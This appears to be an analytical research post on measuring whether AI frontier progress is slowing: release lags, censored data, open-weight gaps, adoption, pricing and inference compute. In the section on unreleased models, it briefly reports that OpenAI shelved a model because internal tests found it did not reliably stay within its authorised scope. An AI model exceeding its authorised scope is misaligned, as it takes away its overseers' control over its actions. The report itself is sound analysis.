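
C′ is the true rate of progress and L′ is how fast the lag is growing. If the lag grows by three months over a year, L′ is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

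Suppose the true frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year while the lag grows from two months to five. On 1 January, the best public model reflects the frontier of 1 November. A year later, it reflects the frontier of 1 August. The public sees only nine months of progress in twelve months, a rise of 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 points. Someone who didn't know the lag had grown would report that progress had slowed by a quarter.

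If the lag instead shrinks from five months to two, the public receives 15 months of progress in a year, or 18.75 points, which looks like an acceleration. A shrinking lag can also hide a slowdown. If the true rate had fallen from 15 points a year to 12, the visible rate would be 12 × 1.25 = 15, and the chart would show no change.

These distortions have limits. A five-month lag can shrink by at most five months, and after that it can no longer make progress look faster. A lag can grow for longer, but to halve the visible rate of progress it would have to grow by six months every year. After two years, companies would be holding models back for a year longer than before, which would be hard to keep secret from customers, departing staff and outside testers. A changing lag could therefore plausibly explain one slow year, but it is a poor explanation for three slow years.

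Small changes in the lag have little effect on the public frontier. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, an extra month of delay lowers it by about 1.2 points. Epoch's margins of error for the record-setting models of 2026 are about 2.5 to 3.4 points, so a change in the lag of less than two or three months would be too small to detect.

The formula also shows that the visible rate reflects the true rate of L months ago. If progress inside the companies stopped today and the lag stayed at five months, the public frontier would keep rising for five months.

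### The dates for recent models

The table gives the earliest dated evidence of several well-known models and the date when customers could use them. GPT-4 is included as history.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | General release | Known interval | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | August 2022 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, preview | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | Unknown |
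| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | March 2026, METR's test of Mythos Preview | 9 June 2026, Fable 5 | 10 to 14 weeks | Unknown for both |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, OpenAI's risk warning | September 2026, to selected customers from the 3rd | At least 27 days | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, announcement | None by early October | Incomplete | Unknown |

The dates for o3 come from Epoch AI, which records the date a developer first published a model separately from the date it released the version Epoch tested. OpenAI changed o3 between the preview and the release, so the 117 days include some further development. Fable 5 is a later model of the same class as Mythos Preview, so that row measures how long the public waited for a model of that class. Epoch AI gives an ECI score for Fable 5 but none for Mythos Preview, so a reader of its chart would date Anthropic's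 advance to June.

Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had warned of risks from GPT-6 Astra's possible cyber capabilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access, and thezvi complained in early October that he couldn't yet try it.

The known intervals shorten from about seven months for GPT-4 to about one for GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that the release lag has fallen, because the intervals have different starting points. Only GPT-4's begins at the end of training, while the others begin when a company or an outside tester happened to reveal the model. GPT-6 Astra could have finished training long before August.

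Even if the lag has fallen, the drop can't explain most of the acceleration since 2023. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 came out 39 months apart. If the lag had dropped from seven months to zero in that time, the public would have received 46 months of progress in 39, which would raise the visible rate by 18%. If the whole drop had happened in one year, it would have raised that year's rate by 58%. Both increases are too small to account for Epoch's trend for reasoning models, which is more than twice as steep as its trend for earlier ones.

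Outsiders can sometimes use the date in a model's technical name to narrow down when it was finished. Epoch's records show that the name of Claude Opus 4.5 carries the date 1 November 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 24 November. If the date marks when Anthropic fixed that version, the release lag was at least 23 days. The same method gives a lag of at least 14 days for Claude Haiku 4.5. It can't establish a lag for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, because the dates in their names match their release dates.

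Outside testing can provide better evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, so any model METR tested must have existed by 16 March. If developers later disclosed which public releases those models became, outsiders could work out a minimum lag for each.

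### Models that haven't come out

A model's full release lag is known only once the model is released. Leaving out unreleased models makes the average lag too short, because the models with the longest waits are the most likely to be missing.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. thezvi noted that OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a day after pulling Astra. Customers didn't get a new Astra until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra from September.

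A list of released models would go straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, leaving the shelved model out of the average lag. Counting its lag as zero would be even worse. The right approach is to record its lag as longer than the time it has waited so far, even if nobody outside OpenAI knows when that wait began. Statisticians call this a censored observation. When a medical study ends with some patients still alive, researchers likewise record only that those patients survived at least that long. Dropping them would make the study badly underestimate survival.

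Suppose a company has finished five models. It released three of them after two, three and four months, and the other two are still unreleased after five and six months. The average lag for the released models is three months. Counting the unreleased ones at their current ages raises the average to four months, and the true average must be higher because their lags are still growing. The median is already known to be four months, because that is the third-shortest of the five lags no matter when the last two models come out.

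Now suppose the company finished a sixth model one month ago. Adding it to the average as a one-month lag would be misleading, because the company has hardly had time to release it. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool in medical studies, avoids this by counting each model only at ages it has reached. The sixth model hasn't reached two months, so only the other five count from that age on. The company released one of them at two months, leaving 4/5 unreleased, then one of the remaining four at three months and one of the remaining three at four months. The estimated share still unreleased after four months is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40%. The share first drops below half at four months, so the median lag is still four months.

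The method assumes that the unreleased models will eventually come out in much the same way as the others. That is reasonable for a model that finished training last month, but not for one that a company has shelved. A sensible check is to do the calculation twice, once counting GPT-6.1 Astra as awaiting release and once assuming it will never be released. If the two results differ a lot, the data are too thin to show whether the lag is growing.

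Leaving out unreleased models can also create a false trend. Suppose lags always range from two to six months. In December, the public models that finished training in September all have lags of about three months or less, because the slower ones haven't been released yet. A chart of released models by training date would therefore show the lag falling in the latest months, even though lags hadn't changed. Using that chart to correct the public trend would add a false slowdown.

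Anthropic's Model 2, still unreleased more than three months after its training ended, is another incomplete lag.

One company's delay doesn't necessarily hold back the public frontier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's combined index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, it scored 62 on the index's latest version, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, 60 for Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. A growing lag distorts the overall frontier only if the leading companies delay together, or if the company that delays is far ahead.

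### Why a lag grows or shrinks

A longer release lag can be bad news about a model or have nothing to do with its quality. The possible reasons leave different evidence:

| Reason for a longer lag | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weak results | Outside testers find that the model is no better than the one on sale, and the company's own staff don't prefer it |
| Safety testing | The company or outside testers describe specific failures, and models without those failures come out on time |
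| Scarce computing capacity | Existing models have tight usage limits or waiting lists, and the release follows an expansion of capacity |
| Commercial secrecy | Staff rely on the model for months and outsiders confirm that it is strong, but the company sets no release date |

The evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. The reported failure was specific, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, which according to thezvi had done better than its predecessor on the company's alignment tests. Admitting that a model exceeds its authority also makes a company look bad, so it is a less likely excuse for a disappointing flagship, though still a possible one.

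The next release also makes it unlikely that OpenAI had run out of improvements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and nine points higher on a test of scientific work. The independent index also shows a gain of about five points. These gains don't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra was strong, since they could have come from later work.

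A pause in training slows the true frontier, while a delayed release affects only when the public can use a finished model.

Commercial secrecy and safety are harder to separate as reasons for delaying a release, because a company can have both motives and will usually mention the more respectable one. Internal use can help rule out a third reason, weak results. Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains from its best internal model, which suggests that weak results weren't why the company held it back. To tell secrecy from safety, outsiders would need to know whether the company had finished its safety tests. If a model passed them in July and was still unavailable in December, that would point towards secrecy or a shortage of computing capacity.

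A shorter lag can also have more than one cause. Testing may have become easier, for instance because AI now does more of it, or a rival's launch may have forced the company to hurry. Easier testing should shorten the lag for most models, even when no rival has just launched anything, whereas competitive pressure should produce early releases soon after a rival's success, perhaps followed by a longer wait.

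OpenAI seems to have released GPT-5.2 under competitive pressure. The model came out on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and four weeks after OpenAI's own GPT-5.1. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, OpenAI had paused less important projects and pushed to speed up development in response to Gemini 3.

GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.2, set an ECI record that lasted 56 days. The next record was only 1.2 points higher, while the trend of 14 points a year implied a gain of about 2.1. The smaller gain is consistent with OpenAI having brought some of early 2026's progress forward into December, though a difference of one point could easily be noise. Progress seemed to slow between the December and February releases, but the March release reversed that slowdown by raising the record to 158.6.

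### How far behind open-weight models are

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or eight ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11).

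Their definition of a match is lenient. They repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. If they had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. Under the lenient rule, an open model can catch up more easily when the scores are less certain, so poorer data can make the lag look shorter.

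The estimate also varies with the test:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photos.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.
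- *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose poorer versions may exaggerate the gap.

A single model's measured lag can differ widely between indexes. Using Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, a level that closed models first passed with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out. The open-weight Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, scored 157.3, which closed models had first passed 4.4 months earlier, so the lag fell by more than a third with one release.

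Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. The rise to four months is weak evidence that closed models are extending their lead, because the earlier seven-point gap is at the edge of the newer interval and the Institute's cyber estimate moved in the opposite direction.

A change in the open-weight lag would be a slow and ambiguous sign of a frontier slowdown. If closed and open models both improve by 14 points a year and open models are eight points behind, the lag is 8 ÷ 14 of a year, or about seven months. If closed models then slow to seven points a year and open models don't, the gap in points starts shrinking immediately and reaches four points after seven months. The lag in time doesn't change during those seven months, because open models are still reaching levels that closed models passed before the slowdown.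 It then falls by one month every month.

The gap in points is therefore the better early signal, but it shrinks just as quickly when open models speed up as when closed ones slow down. It can also shrink because closed developers keep their best models private. Edwards and Emberson warn that unreleased closed models probably make their estimate too low. And if open developers depend on distillation, which means training their models on the output of closed ones, a slowdown at the frontier could slow them too and leave the gap unchanged. Separate rates of progress for open and closed models are more informative than the lag between them.

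The lag matters more for safety than for judging the trend. AISI explains that the lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare with the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

### Why slow adoption says little about the frontier

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The Economist described adoption as flat in late 2025, in an article that Mint reprinted as *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. The article estimated that the share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms with more than 250 employees.

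The 11% and 18% adoption figures are only days apart, but they can't be read as a rise because they were measured differently. The Economist's 11% was based on an older, narrower question, which covered only AI used in producing goods and services, and gave more weight to firms with more employees. The question stayed the same between the 18% and 22% figures, so that rise is a fair comparison.

The flat figures also came out during a period of rapid progress. Between October and December 2025 the ECI record rose by almost five points, about twice what the trend implied.

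Surveys like these can't measure the adoption lag of a particular model. A firm that drafts emails with a two-year-old chatbot and a firm that runs its software department with the latest agents both answer yes. If the first firm switches to a much better model, the share of firms answering yes doesn't change.

Many users also have little reason to notice a better model. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report in The Information that improvements to OpenAI's models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered everyday questions well. Over the same year, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, which mostly benefited people who use coding agents.

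Growing adoption is no better evidence that the frontier is advancing. The rise from 18% to 22% in eight months is a gain of 0.25 logits. If adoption continued along an S-shaped curve at that pace, about half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2029, even if no developer released a better model after July 2026.

Adoption of a new use can also grow very quickly at first. In late November 2026, thezvi reported that purchases made through AI agents had increased 80-fold in three months from a tiny base, which he attributed to agents becoming good enough for ordinary consumers to find helpful. A modest improvement can have that effect if it makes a product good enough that people are willing to rely on it, so the size of the increase is weak evidence of how much the models improved.

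## Reading the mix of releases: more capability, or the same for less money and time

In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices in the previous six weeks. Some readers would take that as a sign of a slowdown, because a company that can't build a better model can still sell its existing one for less or make it answer faster.

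Cheap releases can also follow from a advance in capability, because a company with a strong new model can distil it into a smaller one and sell that at a fraction of the price. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* names distillation as one cause of falling prices, along with quantisation, which reduces the memory a model needs. Lower costs are also a form of progress because they make more work worth automating, though they don't make the best models more capable.

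Customer demand would lead companies to release cheap models whether or not frontier progress was slowing. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) found that about 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, went to models that weren't close to the best available. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the traffic. They offered about 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's price. OpenRouter's data excludes requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these figures probably understate the use of expensive models.

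### Sorting the releases

Two questions, taken in order, are enough to classify a release:

1. Does the model beat every earlier one on a broad index? If so, it is a record.
2. If not, does it match an earlier record at a lower cost per task, or in less time? If so, it is a cost-led release.

A model that does neither, such as a rival's attempt to catch up, is little evidence about the frontier.

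When a model sets a record by a small margin, the difference may be noise. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the 90% interval on its score was 3.6 points wide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new scoring method that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. A reader could count a new record only if there is, say, a 90% chance that the model is more capable than the previous record holder.

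Cost comparisons should also hold service speed constant, because companies sell the same model at several speeds. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a batch service at half the standard price and an "Ultrafast" mode at three times the standard price. Comparing one model's Ultrafast price with another's batch price could suggest a sixfold saving where none exists.

Once the releases are sorted, the useful numbers are the gap between records, the size of each record and the price of a fixed level of capability. The table covers the first two. The scores up to Claude Fable 5 are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The last two scores are from Bogaart and colleagues and use the new method.

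| Record-setting model | Released | ECI | Gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
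| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
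| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 169 | about 6.5 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 5 | 67 |

The change of method moved strong models' scores by about one point on average, so GPT-6 Astra's gain could be about a point larger or smaller than shown.

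### The lull of 2023 and 2024

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by only 3.8 points in 15 months. An earlier edition of the index scored GPT-4 slightly lower, which made the rise 4.2 points. Over the same period, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both cheaper than GPT-4. PYMNTS, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of performance matching GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This looks like the clearest case of the proposed signal, in which the frontier barely moves while prices fall sharply.

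Over the next 15 and a half months, up to GPT-5 Pro, the record rose by 20.3 points, five times as much as in the slow period after GPT-4. The share of models that set records hardly changed, though it should have changed a lot if the mix of releases were a good signal. Epoch AI's list includes 22 models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the slow period, and four of them (18%) set records. In the fast period, the same companies released 43 models on the list, and seven (16%) set records. Each new record raised the previous one by almost three points on average in the fast period, compared with about one point in the slow period.

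These counts depend on which models Epoch AI chose to include. The pattern arises because companies release whole families of models at once. On the day OpenAI set a record with GPT-5, it also released GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, so a big advance adds more cheap models to the list than record-setting ones.

In June 2024, these figures showed that the public frontier had risen slowly since GPT-4, by about three points a year. They gave less reason to expect that pace to continue, because all but 0.3 points of the rise had come in the previous 16 weeks, so the frontier was already speeding up. Starting from GPT-4 also made progress look slower, because GPT-4 was itself a large jump. Measured from GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 in March 2022 in Epoch AI's earlier edition, the record had risen by about five points a year, close to the long-run pace of non-reasoning models.

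The index was also imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval ran from 120.8 to 130.1, so the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about nine points. And the observer couldn't see OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were almost certainly well into development and came out 12 weeks later. The observer could sensibly have concluded that the past year had been slow and that the next one was very uncertain.

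### The second half of 2026

The signal gave a false alarm in the summer of 2026. After Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, no model beat it for 86 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that scored 156.2, the same as the record from February, and Google released two cheap Flash models. In the middle of those 86 days, PYMNTS published its headline about competing on price. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra had raised the record by more than six points.

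Three checks would have given reason not to call a slowdown. The gap was shorter than two earlier ones in the era of reasoning models, and OpenAI had said on 7 August that a powerful unreleased model might pose serious cyber risks. Fable 5's score also remained within the range that Epoch AI expected of the next record-setting model until the middle of September.

The main releases since then fall into both groups:

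| Release | Evidence on capability | List price per million tokens, input and output | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | ECI 169 | $10 and $50 | Record |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99% likely to be less capable than GPT-6 Astra | | Not a record after Astra |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% likely to be less capable than GPT-6 Astra | $4 and $20 | Cost-led |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | One point below GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index | $2 and $10 | Cost-led |
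| Claude Fable 5.2 | ECI 174 | | Record |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI | $8 and $40 | Cost-led |

A model's place in its company's range is a poor guide to whether its release offers more capability or the same capability for less. Fable is Anthropic's expensive line and Opus its cheaper one, but Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs like Fable 5.1 on many tasks. Bogaart and colleagues' probabilities suggest that Opus 5.5 is probably the more capable of the two. They also imply a 28% chance that it is better than GPT-6 Astra, at 40% of Astra's list price, so a release focused on cost came close to setting a capability record.

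GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify. thezvi reports in *AI #195* that it equals Fable 5.2 on the ECI but scores lower on Artificial Analysis's index. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, though Fable's result leaves out nine tasks. In December thezvi judged the new Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical respects, and continued to use mostly Opus 5.5. Astra matched a record that was eight days old and probably cost much less to run, so it narrowly counts as a cost-led release.

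A safety decision can make a lab's releases look more focused on lowering costs than they otherwise would. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, so the public got only the cheaper of the two models it had built, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to thezvi, OpenAI pitched Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price.

Record-setting and cheap models also keep arriving together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covers the week of Fable 5.2, when Meta released Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens and Baidu and Thinking Machines Lab released lower-cost models. In October, Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #192*, thezvi described it as apparently a large leap, though customers couldn't use it yet.

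The record rose by about 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or roughly 27 points a year, nearly twice the reasoning-era trend. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of the range Epoch AI's September trend line predicted for a new record in November. That is roughly what METR's finding implies if Anthropic now leads the industry. But Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point, and the change of scoring method adds some uncertainty.

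Google's Flash models show how cheap models have progressed over a longer period. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 122.5 in May 2024, 6.3 points below the record at the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 in August 2026, 5.4 points below the record. Flash scores therefore rose by almost 35 points in 27 months, slightly more than the frontier did. This fits the view that cheap models benefit from advances first made in frontier models. If the frontier had stalled while Flash models kept improving at their usual pace, they would have closed the 5.4-point gap in a little over four months.

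### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

Estimates of how much cheaper AI gets each year range from not at all to 50-fold. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost, which included both the price of tokens and the number each model used, fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

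*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds price indices from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. An index that follows the same model from month to month fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in a year |
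|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | List price of an unchanged model | 10% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Price per token at constant capability | About twofold |
| Zhu, per task | Price of completed work | None |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI's 2025 study | Price per token at a given test score | Median of about 50-fold |

These figures mostly measure different things. Roodman assumes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, while Zhu's indices cover the whole range of models on offer. If the price per token halves but a task needs twice as many tokens, the price per task stays the same. Zhu could measure the price per task only over a limited period, and because the trend is nearly flat, a different period might show a small rise or fall.

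How fast the cost of a test score falls also depends on how long ago models first reached it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that in Roodman's data the cost falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach a score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would compound to a 75-fold fall and a roughly fivefold one. A study of newly reached scores will therefore find much faster falls than a study of old ones. That range covers Epoch AI's 50-fold figure and other estimates of five- to tenfold.

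Individual examples can show even larger falls in cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* puts the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later, at $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. GPQA Diamond is a widely used public test, so companies may have trained their models to do well on questions like these.

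Prices also depend on profit margins and marketing. Pplware mentions the possibility, which the study did not test, that the first company to reach a new level of capability can charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, some of the fall in prices reflects shrinking profits rather than cheaper computation. Subscribers may also pay far less than list prices. thezvi quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly Claude plan allows use worth $11,726 at list prices with Opus 5.5, but $2,460 with Fable 5.2.

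The disagreement hardly matters for detecting a slowdown, because prices fell quickly whether or not the frontier was moving. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell roughly 19-fold a year between late 2022 and late 2024, a period that includes the lull. Roodman's average since 2023 is 13-fold.

### Scores bought with more computation

Although a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, companies often spend more computation on each task when they set a new record. That spending can hide a slowdown. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending per task adds one logit to a model's score, and that a company tests four generations of models at these budgets:

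| Generation | Spending per task | Published score | Score at $1 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | $1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | $3.20 | 88% | 82% |
| 4 | $32 | 95% | 82% |

At a constant budget, the third generation gains only half a logit and the fourth gains nothing. The published scores still rise by one logit with each generation, so progress looks steady.

The ECI shows signs of a milder version of this. Five of the 13 records that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models belong to OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer than the standard ones. o3-pro scored 0.5 points more than o3, and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 more than GPT-5. The advantage grew to 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the record rose at 16.5 points a year with the Pro versions included, while OpenAI's standard models,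 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, improved at 12.2 points a year.

The difference is only suggestive, because each score has a margin of error of two or three points and standard models can also vary in how much computation they use. Still, following the standard versions as well as the records helps show whether the models themselves are improving.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost per task can rise. Models may spend more on the same task, or they may take on longer tasks that would also cost more to give to a person. Only the first can hide a slowdown. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% of what a human would on tasks at the models' 50% time horizon, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the models have improved. On METR's tasks, then, longer work seems to explain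 most of the extra cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that even if a record first requires a huge budget, the cost of reaching the same level falls quickly afterwards. The piece responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had stressed how much recent progress depends on spending more each time a model runs.

The most recent flagship models appear to need less computation or time per task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of a computer-use test at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says GPT-6.2 Astra does better than its predecessor with fewer tokens. If independent tests confirm these claims, the published scores understate the improvement, because the gap would be larger if the models used the same time or number of tokens.

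### How much weight the signal can bear

The mix of releases is almost worthless as evidence on its own. Among the leading companies' models on Epoch AI's list, 82% failed to set a record in the lull, and 84% failed to in the fast period that followed. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 (82% divided by 84%), so another model that doesn't set a record should barely change a reader's opinion.

A run of cheap releases becomes informative about whether progress is slowing when the time between records also grows, the gains don't get larger to compensate, and cheap models start catching up with the best one. Unreleased models also count. In the summer of 2026, the public record didn't change while OpenAI had a much stronger model waiting to be released. If several developers disclosed internal results that were also flat, a run of cheap releases would more plausibly mean that they had nothing better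 to sell.

The length of a gap between records has to be judged against the size of the last record. If no model beats Fable 5.2's score of 174 by late February 2027, the gap will be the longest since reasoning models appeared. But Fable 5.2 is so far above the old trend of 14 points a year that the trend line won't reach 174 until about mid-April. A winter of cheap models without a new record would be a slowdown from the pace of late 2026, but the frontier would still be at or above its longer trend until about mid-April.

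## Finding the cause: technical limits, scarce inputs or a deliberate pause

If the ECI record stays flat through a winter, the forecast for the following year depends on why. A company can end a deliberate pause in a day, but a shortage of chips or electricity takes years to ease, and diminishing returns last until someone finds a new method.

Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 ECI points a year and then stalls for three months. If a pause caused the stall and has just ended, the frontier should rise about 14 points over the next year. If a shortage has halved the rate, the gain would be about seven points. If the main method has stopped producing improvements and nothing replaces it, the gain could be close to zero.

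### What each cause predicts

A rough formula shows how two different causes can produce the same curve:

annual gain = k × log₁₀(g)

Here g is the factor by which a company's training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) grows in a year, and k is the number of points its models gain from each tenfold increase. The formula leaves out better algorithms, which raise scores even when compute stays the same. If k is 23 and compute grows fourfold, the gain is about 14 points. A technical limit lowers k, while a shortage lowers g. Halving k cuts the gain to about seven points, and so does cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold. A pause in training holds g at 1 until training resumes.

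Outsiders therefore need compute figures to tell a technical limit from a shortage. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues' finding that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons. That figure is hard to update for the leading closed models. Anthropic, for example, removed METR's analysis of its bottlenecks from the public report, as thezvi points out.

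| Cause | What would end it | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | A new method | Compute keeps growing, but each tenfold increase brings smaller gains, at several companies and in unreleased models too |
| Scarce inputs | New factories, power supplies or finance | Training runs stop growing and chips get dearer to rent, but gains for a given amount of compute hold up |
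| Deliberate pause | A decision | Progress stops on a known date at the companies that paused, continues elsewhere and resumes soon after the pause ends |

### The argument from reinforcement learning

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast growth since 2024 was temporary. Much of it came from scaling up reinforcement learning (RL), which had previously used very little of companies' training compute. Companies could therefore scale RL quickly by taking compute from the rest of training. Once RL uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

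In the invented example below, total training compute grows fourfold every year, and RL's share of it rises from 1% to 60% and then stays there. The last column shows each year's growth in RL compute, measured in tenfold increases.

| Year | Total compute | RL share | RL compute | Growth in RL compute | Tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 40 times | 1.6 |
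| 3 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 20 times | 1.3 |
| 4 | 64 | 60% | 38 | 4.8 times | 0.7 |
| 5 | 256 | 60% | 154 | 4 times | 0.6 |

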